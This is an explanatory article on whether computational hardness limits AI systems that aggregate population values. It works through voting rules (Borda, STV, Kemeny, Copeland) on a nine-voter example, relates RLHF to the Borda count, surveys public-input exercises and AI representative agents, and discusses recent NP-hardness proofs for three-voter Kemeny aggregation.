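# Do Computational Limits Constrain AI Systems That Aggregate the Values of Whole Populations?

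## Combining many people's values, and the four things that can limit it

Preference aggregation is the task of turning many people's preferences into one collective decision. Elections, hiring committees, and search tools that merge several rankings of the same pages all do it. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of aggregation methods. Since about 1989, computer scientists have also studied how much computation it takes to find the result. AI developers have recently begun using this theory because they train language models on the judgments of many annotators. When annotators disagree, fitting a single score to all of them amounts to aggregation, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

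Some of the rules that theorists most admire for combining people's values are very hard to compute. This could be a serious obstacle for an AI system meant to act on the values of a whole population. It could also matter much less than not knowing what people want, or than the difficulty of showing them that the count was honest. A small example introduces most of the terms needed to judge between these possibilities.

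### One profile, three winners

Suppose nine people must decide how an AI assistant responds to questions about dangerous drug doses. The assistant can answer in full (Answer), answer with a warning (Warn) or refuse (Decline). These options are called the alternatives, and the nine people are called the voters. Each voter ranks the alternatives from best to worst, and the nine rankings together are called the profile. Theorists write m for the number of alternatives and n for the number of voters, so here m = 3 and n = 9.

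| Number of voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Answer | Warn | Decline |
| 3 | Decline | Warn | Answer |
| 2 | Warn | Decline | Answer |

A voting rule is a procedure that turns a profile into a winner or a collective ranking. Plurality counts only first-place votes, so Answer wins with four, against three for Decline and two for Warn.

On each ballot, the Borda rule gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it, so here first place is worth two points and second place one. Warn wins with 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 points, and Answer and Decline get 8 each.

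Single transferable vote (STV), called instant-runoff or ranked-choice voting when there is one winner, repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first-place votes and transfers its ballots to each voter's next choice. Here it eliminates Warn, whose two ballots move to Decline, and Decline beats Answer five to four.

Different voting methods can pick different winners from the same correctly counted votes, and this doesn't require a peculiar set of rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which Borda, instant runoff and a third well-known method each put a different alternative first.

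Theory can't quite pick out one correct rule for combining people's values. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow set three requirements for such a rule: it must produce a consistent collective ranking from any set of individual rankings, follow the voters when they are unanimous, and order any two alternatives solely by how voters order those two. Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship, in which one voter's preferences always prevail, meets all three. Every non-dictatorial rule fails at least one requirement, so choosing a rule is itself partly a choice of values.

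### Majority cycles and the Kemeny rule

When the alternatives in the table are compared two at a time, five of the nine voters prefer Warn to Answer, and six prefer Warn to Decline. Warn is therefore the Condorcet winner, the alternative that beats every other in head-to-head majority comparison. Many theorists think a rule ought to choose the Condorcet winner when one exists, but neither plurality nor STV does so here. The size of a head-to-head win is called the pairwise majority margin, which is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. Warn's margin over Decline is 6 − 3 = 3.

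Suppose the group of three changes its ranking to Decline, Answer, Warn. They still want the assistant to refuse, but if it does help, they would rather it did so without a lecture. A majority of seven to two now prefers Answer to Warn, a majority of six to three prefers Warn to Decline, and a majority of five to four prefers Decline to Answer. These majorities form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

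*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) collects some empirical studies suggesting that such cycles are rare in real elections. Cycles also cannot occur when the alternatives lie along a line and every voter prefers those nearer to a favorite point. The original profile met this condition, with the alternatives running from permissive to restrictive and Warn in the middle, but it no longer did after the change of mind. A three-way cycle is also impossible if every majority exceeds two thirds of the voters, because any single ranking can agree with at most two of the cycle's three links. Both conditions may fail on questions where people's values really conflict.

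The Kemeny rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, deals with a cycle by finding the least bad way to break it. It selects the ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings. If a collective ranking puts Answer above Warn, it disagrees with the two voters who think otherwise; if it puts Warn above Answer, it disagrees with seven. With three alternatives there are six possible rankings to score:

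| Collective ranking | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| Answer, Warn, Decline | 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 |
| Decline, Answer, Warn | 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 |
| Answer, Decline, Warn | 5 + 2 + 6 = 13 |
| Warn, Decline, Answer | 3 + 7 + 4 = 14 |
| Warn, Answer, Decline | 7 + 3 + 5 = 15 |
| Decline, Warn, Answer | 6 + 4 + 7 = 17 |

The rule therefore selects Answer, Warn, Decline. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) sets out an equivalent calculation. Any ranking must disagree with at least the minority on each pair, which here gives a minimum of 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 disagreements with voters' comparisons. Each majority the ranking overrules adds that majority's margin to the total. The winning ranking overrules only the majority for Decline over Answer, whose margin is 1, so its total is 9 + 1 = 10. The Kemeny rule thus overrules the set of majorities with the smallest total margin such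 that the remaining ones no longer form a cycle. If the majorities form no cycle to begin with, it overrules none of them.

With three alternatives there is only one cycle to break, and the smallest majority in it is the obvious one to overrule. With thirty there may be thousands of overlapping cycles, and overruling the smallest majority in one may do nothing to break the next. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (Zwicker, 2016) shows that these cycles are the source of the difficulty, and why the Borda rule avoids it. Margins split in a unique way into a cyclic part and a remainder with no cyclic tendency. In the example, the margins around the loop are 5, 3 and 1. Their average, 3, is the cyclic part, and the remainder is 2, 0 and −2. An alternative's Borda score depends only on the sum of its margins against all the others, and the cyclic part cancels in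 that sum because each alternative gains 3 against one rival and loses 3 against the other. Under the Kemeny rule, the cyclic part does not cancel.

### Running time, NP-hardness and certificates

Computer scientists measure difficulty by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. A Borda count reads each ballot once, which takes roughly n × m steps for n voters and m alternatives, so doubling the number of voters doubles the work. Running time is polynomial when it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube, and in theory "fast" usually means polynomial. Testing every ranking takes a number of steps that grows much faster, because there are m factorial rankings, or m × (m − 1) × … × 1. Ten alternatives have about 3.6 million rankings. Twenty have about 2.4 billion billion, and a machine that scored a billion of them each second would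 need 77 years.

Listing every ranking is the crudest method, so its slowness proves little about how hard the problem is. NP-hardness concerns all methods, and its definition relies on problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a 3 December post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups, yet anyone given 300 names can quickly check the friendships. The list is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets anyone confirm an answer without recomputing it. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate of this kind. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP,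 so a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, even with only three voters. Verifying a ranking's score is easy, but verifying that the ranking is the best one can be hard, an asymmetry that *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) makes precise. If an official claims that a ranking has at most 10 disagreements, the ranking itself is the certificate, because anyone can add up its disagreements in about n × m² steps. If the official claims that the ranking is the best one, a skeptic can refute a false claim by producing a better ranking, but there is in general no known short proof of a true claim. Recognizing an optimal Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems in which a "no" answer always has a short certificate but a "yes" answer may not.

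NP-hardness is a worst-case notion. It means that no fast algorithm handles every possible profile, assuming that P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms, differs from NP. The profiles people meet in practice may still be easy, as Endriss (2023) warns students in *Computational Social Choice 2023*. The assumption that P differs from NP is also unproved. In his post, Fortnow treats the question as open and expects it to stay open, despite the famous problems that AI systems had recently solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, covers announced solutions for the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations, but none for P versus NP. A proof either way might change less than one expects. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, and that P could differ from NP while existing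 software still handles the problems people care about.

### The argument that a rule must be computable

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick began this line of research by treating a tallying procedure as an algorithm and asking what computational resources it needs, as Bartholdi describes on Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice* page. The main example in their 1989 paper, *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*, is a rule that Lewis Carroll proposed in 1876. Carroll's rule gives each alternative a score equal to the smallest number of swaps between neighbors on the voters' ballots that would make it a Condorcet winner. The lowest score wins. In the nine-voter cycle, Answer needs one swap, Decline two and Warn three, so Answer wins. They proved that for large profiles, it is NP-hard to tell whether a given alternative has won.

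They concluded that a good voting rule should have an efficient method for finding the winner. Otherwise, in a line that Elkind and colleagues quote, "a candidate's mandate might have expired before it was ever recognized". They also showed that the problem is not limited to Carroll's rule. Their "impracticality theorem" covers any rule that treats all alternatives alike, chooses Condorcet winners, and is consistent, meaning that if two groups voting separately reach the same result, they also reach it when they vote together. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (Menton and Singh, 2011) restates the result that every such rule has an NP-hard winner problem. The properties that make a rule attractive can therefore also make its winner hard to compute.

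Later work showed that Carroll's rule is even harder to compute in theory. *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*, by Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (Dodgson was Carroll's real name), proved that finding the winner is as hard as any problem that a fast computer could solve by sending one batch of questions to a machine that answers NP questions instantly. If most complexity theorists are right about how classes of problems like these relate, a true winner under this rule does not always have a short certificate.

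The argument is right that a rule is of little use if nobody can compute its winner. But an NP-hard rule is not necessarily one of these, for the reasons Endriss and Fortnow give, and Bartholdi and colleagues themselves proposed a formulation of Carroll's rule for optimization software. Whether NP-hard rules can be computed for the profiles that AI systems will face is an empirical question.

### Four kinds of limit

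Bartholdi and colleagues identified a computational limit. Even with the complete profile, calculating the outcome may take longer than the time available. This framing assumes that the profile is available, that the ballots are honest, and that the public will believe the result, and each of these assumptions can fail separately.

An informational limit is a lack of information about what people want. Suppose the nine voters had reported only their first choices. The count would be four, three and two both before and after the group of three changed its mind, even though that change moves the Borda and Kemeny winner from Warn to Answer. No computer, however fast, could detect the change from first choices alone. Fuller ballots take voters more time and effort, and an AI model can produce far more responses than people could ever rank. Halpern and colleagues stress that in AI training, only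 a small subset of the people concerned compare responses, and they compare only a sparse selection.

A strategic limit arises when people, or impostors, answer so as to steer the result. Under plurality, the original profile elects Answer, which the group of two likes least. If those two name Decline instead of Warn, Decline wins five to four. One person could also make Decline win by registering two fake accounts that vote for it. Tactical voting by real people has no complete cure, because Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more alternatives, voters can manipulate every non-trivial voting rule by misreporting their preferences. The theorem covers rules without an element of chance, and there are exceptions for restricted sets of preferences, such as those along a line. Fake accounts are a separate problem because they affect who votes.

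The last limit is checkability, which covers whether outsiders can confirm the outcome and whether they will accept it. Nine people can recount an STV election on a sheet of paper, but for a Kemeny ranking of thirty alternatives they may have to trust whoever ran the software. If the ballots are secret, they cannot repeat even a simple count. People can also verify a result and still reject it. For example, STV elects Decline from the original profile, and the arithmetic is correct, but six of the nine voters prefer Warn to Decline and may reasonably ask why Warn lost.

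## How AI developers combine human judgments today

AI developers mostly combine human judgments without holding a vote. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare a language model's responses and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. In voting terms, the annotators are the voters and the responses are the alternatives. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) write in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that RLHF "largely sidesteps" the question of how to reconcile people who disagree. But training still has to resolve their disagreements, and it does so roughly as the Borda rule would.

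### From comparisons to a trained model

The developer starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and, usually, on examples of good answers. The developer samples several responses to a prompt, and an annotator reads two of them and marks the better one. When annotators rank a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs.

The next step turns these labels into numbers. A reward model is a learned function that gives each response y a score r(y). The developer assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring y to another response y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

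P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to prefer either one. A response that scores 1 point higher is preferred 73 percent of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher is preferred 95 percent of the time. For each label recording that an annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the training procedure adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))), called the Bradley–Terry loss. The penalty is large when the rejected response has the higher score. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty.

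The developer then trains the language model itself to produce high-scoring responses, with a second penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. If this training reached its exact optimum, the new probability of each response y would be its old probability multiplied by e^(β·r(y)), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here r(y) is the response's score, and β sets how much the score counts relative to the penalty.

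This process involves a good deal of guesswork because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the reward model has to generalize to responses, prompts and people not covered by its training data.

### Why the result is a Borda count

To identify which voting rule the developer is in effect using, Halpern and colleagues consider an idealized case. They assume the developer knows exactly what share of annotators prefers each response to each other one, and can give each response any score. The scores that minimize the Bradley–Terry loss then rank the responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score here is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn competitor.

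The proof is short. At the minimum, nudging any single score up or down cannot reduce the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to each r(y) is zero. Working out that slope gives

Borda(y) = average over competitors z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

In words, the win rate that the scores predict for y must equal its actual win rate. The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises whenever r(y) rises. So the response with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had this equation long before language models existed.

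In the original nine-voter profile, Warn had 11 Borda points, and Answer and Decline had 8 each. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the same voters' comparisons gives Answer and Decline equal scores and puts Warn 0.45 higher, which implies that 61 percent of voters prefer Warn to each alternative. In fact, 56 percent prefer it to Answer and 67 percent prefer it to Decline. No three scores can reproduce both percentages and the five-to-four preference for Decline over Answer, so the fit averages the two percentages.

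The last stage of RLHF can magnify a lead as small as 0.45. If the starting model gave the three responses equal probability, training with β = 1 would raise Warn's share to 44 percent, and β = 10 would raise it to 98 percent. The four voters who like Answer best would then hardly ever see it. Some theorists like the Borda rule because it favors compromises like Warn. Critics reply that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

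Many developers change the rule by keeping only the majority's label for each pair and discarding the split among annotators as noise. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these majority labels ranks responses by the number of head-to-head majorities they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the original profile, Warn wins two contests, Decline one and Answer none, so Answer and Decline no longer tie. Once the group of three changes its mind and creates the cycle, each response wins one contest. The Copeland rule then produces a three-way tie, while the Borda rule still elects Answer, with 11 points to 8 each for Warn and Decline.

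Neither rule is hard to compute, since both need only a table of pairwise results, which takes about n × m² steps to fill in. RLHF uses a great deal of computing power to train large neural networks, but none to search through rankings. The match with Borda is only approximate in practice, because a reward model's shared parameters tie the scores of all responses together. The model can even rank a response below one that every annotator likes less.

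### Near-duplicate responses

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, but in RLHF a language model generates the candidates, and a model that answers the same prompt many times tends to give a few answers in many wordings.

In the cyclic profile, the model could produce three wordings of the refusal instead of one. The voters are indifferent between the wordings, so each one gets half a win against each of the others.

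| Response | Points with one refusal on the list | Points with three refusals on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 11 | 19 |
| Warn | 8 | 20 |
| Decline (each wording) | 8 | 17 |

Warn overtakes Answer, though no voter has changed any opinion. The extra refusals don't help refusal itself, but they help Warn because six of the nine voters prefer Warn to each refusal, while only four prefer Answer to each refusal. Taking majority labels first does not prevent this, because Warn now wins three contests, one against each refusal, and every other response wins one.

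Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy from Ariel Procaccia and coauthors, who proved that standard Bradley–Terry training has this weakness. The remedy weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other candidate. Three wordings of one refusal then carry roughly as much weight together as a single refusal would, and adding a fourth changes little. But someone has to choose how to measure the distance between texts. Depending on that choice, a curt refusal and one that gives a poison helpline's number might count as the same response or as two, which can change the result.

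### Asking the public directly

RLHF leaves values implicit in a mass of labels. Some developers have also asked members of the public outright how AI should behave.

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 Americans to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The organizers matched the participants to the US adult population by age, gender, income and geography. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, which left 275 statements.

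To choose among the statements, the organizers used software that sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. Each statement's score was the product of the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. A statement with 60 percent support in both groups scores 0.36, while one with unanimous support in one group and 20 percent in the other scores 0.20, although average support across the groups is the same. The organizers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own "constitution" (the list of principles it used to train its Claude models). This put the cut-off at 0.723. The statements below it included one placing the common good above individual rights and another placing individual liberty above collective welfare. This selection rule is trivial to compute, and it avoids hard conflicts by leaving them out of the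 result.

Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, but the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested.

*Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, describes several difficulties, but counting votes is not among them. The organizers thought their sample was small and not globally representative. They trained small models partly to stay within a computing budget. They had to rewrite the public's statements in the form the training method required, and they reused a set of training prompts that did not cover all the new principles. They merged similar statements so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight, then wondered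 whether the repetition showed what the majority cared about. They doubted that they could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors.

OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead of writing rules. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about a thousand people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. To compare their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

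Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, an AI model proposed changes and tested whether they improved the match with participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the material and drafted the changes. The researcher caught things the automated method missed, such as how participants would want a model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent, but OpenAI says manual drafting will not work well with many more participants. The automated method scales, but OpenAI worries that people may not see it as legitimate because its steps are hard to interpret. For both methods, OpenAI decided through internal review which changes to adopt, postpone or set aside, and nobody asked participants afterward whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

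Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a 2024 AI system, uses participants' written opinions to draft a statement the group might endorse, then revises it in response to their criticism. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and many moved toward a shared view. The developers also tried it in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of UK residents. The system writes a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needs several minutes, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. Participants still need time to write their opinions and to read and criticize the drafts.

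The exercises published in 2026 are much larger, but they collect opinions without turning them into decisions. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 volunteers in 159 countries, all of them Claude users, over one week in December 2025. Another AI system sorted their answers into categories. To reach people who didn't use Claude, Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans, weighted to match the population aged 16 and over. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Anthropic calls the survey a baseline for tracking opinion, and its announcement gives no rule for how the answers would change a model's behavior.

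*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, concludes that attempts to democratize alignment do not seem to have been "meaningfully adopted". This slightly understates what OpenAI did, since it amended its Spec. Still, OpenAI's staff made the final decisions, and Anthropic put the public's constitution into experimental models. The number of participants was also small relative to the populations concerned, as 1,002 people are about one in 260,000 American adults.

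A small sample can be good, but that depends on who is in it. Dai (2026) notes in *Who is the public?* that academic studies typically pay participants up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. Researchers at a workshop Dai organized weren't sure how this pay affects who takes part. Product users, paid study participants and people who volunteer complaints are different groups, so a developer who picks one is deciding whose values count before applying any voting rule.

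### Agents that deliberate for people

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on behalf of their users, because even AI-mediated discussion takes up a lot of each participant's time. The largest test of this idea so far is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a November study by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago.

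In their system, a "pluralistic agent" first interviews the person it represents. It then joins a text discussion with other people's agents, where each agent sends one message per round. A separate AI agent, the Policy Writer, drafts the group's policy and revises it during the discussion.

The researchers first ran the system with simulated people, who agreed almost at once in 1,000 discussions about rules for groups of AI agents. Afterward, 90 percent said their own group's policy contained the rule they most wanted, but 69 percent said the same of another group's policy. Apparently a list of sensible-sounding rules can please nearly everyone. The researchers therefore switched to a task that forced trade-offs, in which each group had to divide a budget among four priorities. In cybersecurity, for example, these were defenses, tools, standards and legal liability.

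They ran 5,947 of these budget discussions, again with simulated people, and randomly varied the instructions each person gave the agent. They measured a person's influence by how closely the final budget matched what that person had wanted, scored as 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. For example, a person who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent for four items and got 25 percent for each would score 80.

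Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative, or state their person's preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers worked less well than stating them accurately. Agents who spoke later in a round did better than those who spoke earlier. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to argue analytically or through personal stories made no detectable difference.

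In a second run, which used only Google's Gemini models as representatives, the final budget was on average 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes than the budget of another group discussing the same topic. This difference is a rough measure of the effect of having an agent present. Raising the message length from 5 words to 100 added about 3.4 points, and going from the most cooperative setting to the least added about 3.1. Together, these two instructions could shift an agent's influence by about 6.5 points, slightly more than the average effect of having an agent present. Under the Borda rule, by contrast, every ballot has the same weight however long its author talks.

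The last experiment brought in real people. The researchers recruited Americans through an online platform with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and kept 746 after excluding those who failed an attention check. Each person went through three processes in random order, on randomly chosen topics:

- In Direct Discussion, the person debated with four AI agents playing simulated people.
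- In Pluralistic Agents, an agent asked the person three questions and then took the person's place in the debate.
- In Single AI, the Policy Writer interviewed the person, added four mock interviews with simulated people, and wrote the budget alone.

Participants liked speaking for themselves best. On a ten-point scale, they gave Direct Discussion 7.6 on average, Pluralistic Agents 6.9 and Single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between Single AI and Direct Discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining gap in perceived fairness was too small to distinguish from chance. The 68 percent figure matches the questionnaire people filled in after each process, where agents beat Single AI by 0.26 standard deviations and Direct Discussion beat it by 0.38. The same calculation gives about 58 percent for the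 final side-by-side comparison and about 40 percent for the ratings people gave during the process.

People mostly thought their agent had represented them accurately, and differences in those judgments explained almost none of the remaining satisfaction gap. Some missed having a say after the interview. One participant felt the agent had been "steamrolled", and people liked being represented more when their agents happened to be less cooperative. If users learn this, they will ask for stubborn agents, and everyone may end up with one. Eighty percent were moderately or extremely worried that bad actors could manipulate such a system.

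These results describe how the process felt to participants. Each discussion included at most one real person, so none required reconciling two people's values. The budget task was also too simple to show whether the agents reached better decisions.

Scaling up would also make computation a constraint again, though of a more ordinary kind than NP-hardness. Anthis and colleagues warn that a single discussion among millions of agents would require a great deal of computation. If every agent reads every message, the total reading grows with the square of the number of agents. With a million agents and fifty words a message, each agent would have to read fifty million words before its next reply. Groups of five would cut that to two hundred words. The researchers suggest a similar approach, in which small committees make proposals that other committees discuss and revise, but they have not tested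 how much of each person's view would be preserved.

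## Whether more people or more options make aggregation hard

Under the Kemeny voting rule, extra voters add very little computation, but ten extra alternatives can turn a calculation of minutes into one of days. Computing the result is NP-hard even with only three voters. A discussion among AI agents, by contrast, slows down as more of them join, because each has to read what the others write.

### Counting the ballots and searching the rankings

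The Kemeny rule uses the ballots only to fill in the table of pairwise results, which gives the majority margin for each pair of options. With n voters and m options, there are m × (m − 1) / 2 pairs, so filling in the table takes about n × m² steps. The computer can then discard the ballots. From then on, the number of voters affects only the size of the numbers in the table, which have at most eight digits for ten million voters.

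Suppose ten million people each rank ten policies. Ten policies make 45 pairs, so counting everyone's preferences within each pair takes 450 million comparisons, or about half a second on a machine that does a billion simple steps per second. The machine must then find the best of 3.6 million possible rankings. Many of these rankings have the same lower part, so dynamic programming saves effort by working out each shared part once and storing the result. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (Bredereck 2009) describes such a method, which Nadja Betzler and coauthors developed.

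The method finds the best ranking of every subset of the alternatives, starting with the smallest subsets. Some alternative x has to come first in each subset. Putting x first produces a disagreement with every voter who prefers another member of the subset to x, once for each such member. That number is the same however the other members are arranged below x, so they should go in their own best order, which the computer has already found. If K(S) is the smallest possible number of disagreements over the alternatives in S, and N(y, x) is the number of voters who prefer y to x, then

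K(S) = minimum over x in S of [K(S without x) + sum of N(y, x) over every other y in S].

In the nine-voter cycle, the method first finds the fewest disagreements for each pair, which is 3 for Warn and Decline, 4 for Answer and Decline, and 2 for Answer and Warn. Putting Answer first adds 2 + 5 disagreements to the 3 for Warn and Decline, for a total of 10. Putting Decline first adds 4 + 6 to the 2 for Answer and Warn, for a total of 12. Putting Warn first adds 7 + 3 to the 4 for Answer and Decline, for a total of 14. Answer has the lowest total and therefore comes first, as it did when all six rankings were scored.

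Ten alternatives have 1,024 subsets, counting the empty one, and the search takes about 23,000 additions. Counting the ballots is some 20,000 times as much work. But each further alternative doubles the number of subsets, and the search soon overtakes the count:

| Alternatives | Time to count pairs for ten million voters | Subsets | Time to search the subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 seconds | 1,024 | 0.00002 seconds |
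| 20 | 2 seconds | 1 million | 0.1 seconds |
| 30 | 4 seconds | 1.1 billion | 4 minutes |
| 40 | 8 seconds | 1.1 trillion | 5 days |
| 100 | 50 seconds | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 100 million billion years |

If all eight billion people on Earth ranked 100 alternatives, the same machine could count the pairs in about 11 hours, but it could never finish the search by this method.

In 2009, Bredereck put the practical limit at about 30 alternatives and found that the number of ballots made no noticeable difference. One set of tests used Formula One seasons from 1961 to 2008, treating each race as a voter and each driver as an alternative. The program ranked the drivers for almost every season within a few hours.

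Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable when only one quantity, here the number of options m, makes the running time grow explosively. Some variants of the Kemeny rule are also fixed-parameter tractable in m. *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2023) gives a method that stores several of the best rankings for each subset of options to produce a list of top-scoring rankings. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) covers a variant that also counts disagreements about the favorite in larger sets, and its method takes about 2^m × m² × n steps for n people. Optimization software can often skip most of the search.

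### Why three voters are enough

If the difficulty came from having many voters, the problem should be easy with few. It is easy with one or two. A single ballot is its own Kemeny ranking. With two ballots, either one is a Kemeny ranking, because each pair of options they order differently adds one disagreement whichever order is chosen, and either ballot keeps the order of every pair they agree on.

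The early proofs of hardness left open what happens with only a few voters. They use a diagram with an arrow from x to y whenever a majority prefers x to y. Finding the fewest arrows to reverse so that no cycle remains is NP-hard, and David McGarvey proved in 1953 that any such diagram can arise from some set of ballots. But Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues point out in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) that the number of voters needed can grow almost as fast as the number of alternatives. A few ballots can't produce every diagram. For 19 alternatives, there are about 3 × 10⁵¹ diagrams without ties, but only about 3 × 10⁵⁰ ways to choose three ballots. The smallest diagram without ties that three voters cannot produce has eight alternatives.

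This gap in the theory mattered for web search, where a handful of search engines act as voters and each ranks hundreds of pages. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001) proved in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* that four rankings are enough to make the problem NP-hard. Their proof takes any hard diagram, puts a new alternative in the middle of each arrow, and leaves all other pairs tied, which an even number of voters allows. The smallest number of arrows that must be reversed to break all the cycles stays the same, and four voters can always produce the new diagram.

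An odd number of voters can't tie on a pair of options, so every pair must have an arrow and this trick fails. Bachmeier and colleagues proved hardness for seven voters by adapting a more difficult proof. Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings to any profile changes no margin, so their result also gives hardness for every larger odd number. The cases of three and five voters remained open until July 2026, when Peters and Madarasi independently proved hardness for three, and therefore for five.

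Both proofs use the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. The task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Peters turns any network into three ballots whose Kemeny ranking gives the best division.

In the construction, each point becomes six blocks of alternatives, A to F. The three voters rank the blocks AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF. In most pairs, the majority prefers the block that comes earlier in the alphabet, but D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Of the 720 possible orders of the blocks, ABCDEF and DAEBFC overrule the fewest majorities, three each, so these two orders can represent the two sides of the network.

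Each link adds two more alternatives. One can be ranked with fewer disagreements if at least one end of the link is on the left, and the other if at least one end is on the right. Both can be ranked this way only when the link crosses between the sides. Each crossing link thus saves the same number of disagreements, so the ranking with the fewest disagreements has the most crossing links. Peters gives every block a huge number of alternatives, M, so that breaking a switch adds at least M² disagreements, more than all the links together could save. A fast method for three-voter Kemeny rankings would therefore solve maximum cut quickly, so the three-voter problem is NP-hard too.

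An AI model found this reduction. Peters had been asking language models to prove the five-voter case for some time, with little success. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a mode in which OpenAI's model uses many subagents, then proved it in one attempt after working on its own for about 6 hours and 45 minutes. The proof was complicated, with 26 alternatives in each switch. Peters had GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 simplify it, then asked for a proof for three voters, which GPT-5.6 found in roughly four hours. Peters simplified that proof further and wrote the paper. He found the models very bad at explaining their thinking. Claude models also helped him formalize the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument.

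The theorem concerns how difficulty grows with the number of alternatives. Its hard profiles look nothing like real ballots, since even a network of ten points becomes more than 800 million alternatives. The subset method can aggregate three voters' rankings of 30 alternatives in minutes. But the theorem does show that a small committee's rankings are not always easy to aggregate. Aggregating three automated judges' rankings of several hundred AI responses could be harder than aggregating ten million people's rankings of ten policies.

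### When large majorities remove the difficulty

In the three-voter constructions, the voters split two to one on every pair of alternatives, so each majority is exactly two thirds. Madarasi proves that if the majority on every pair is larger than two thirds, the Kemeny ranking is quick to find.

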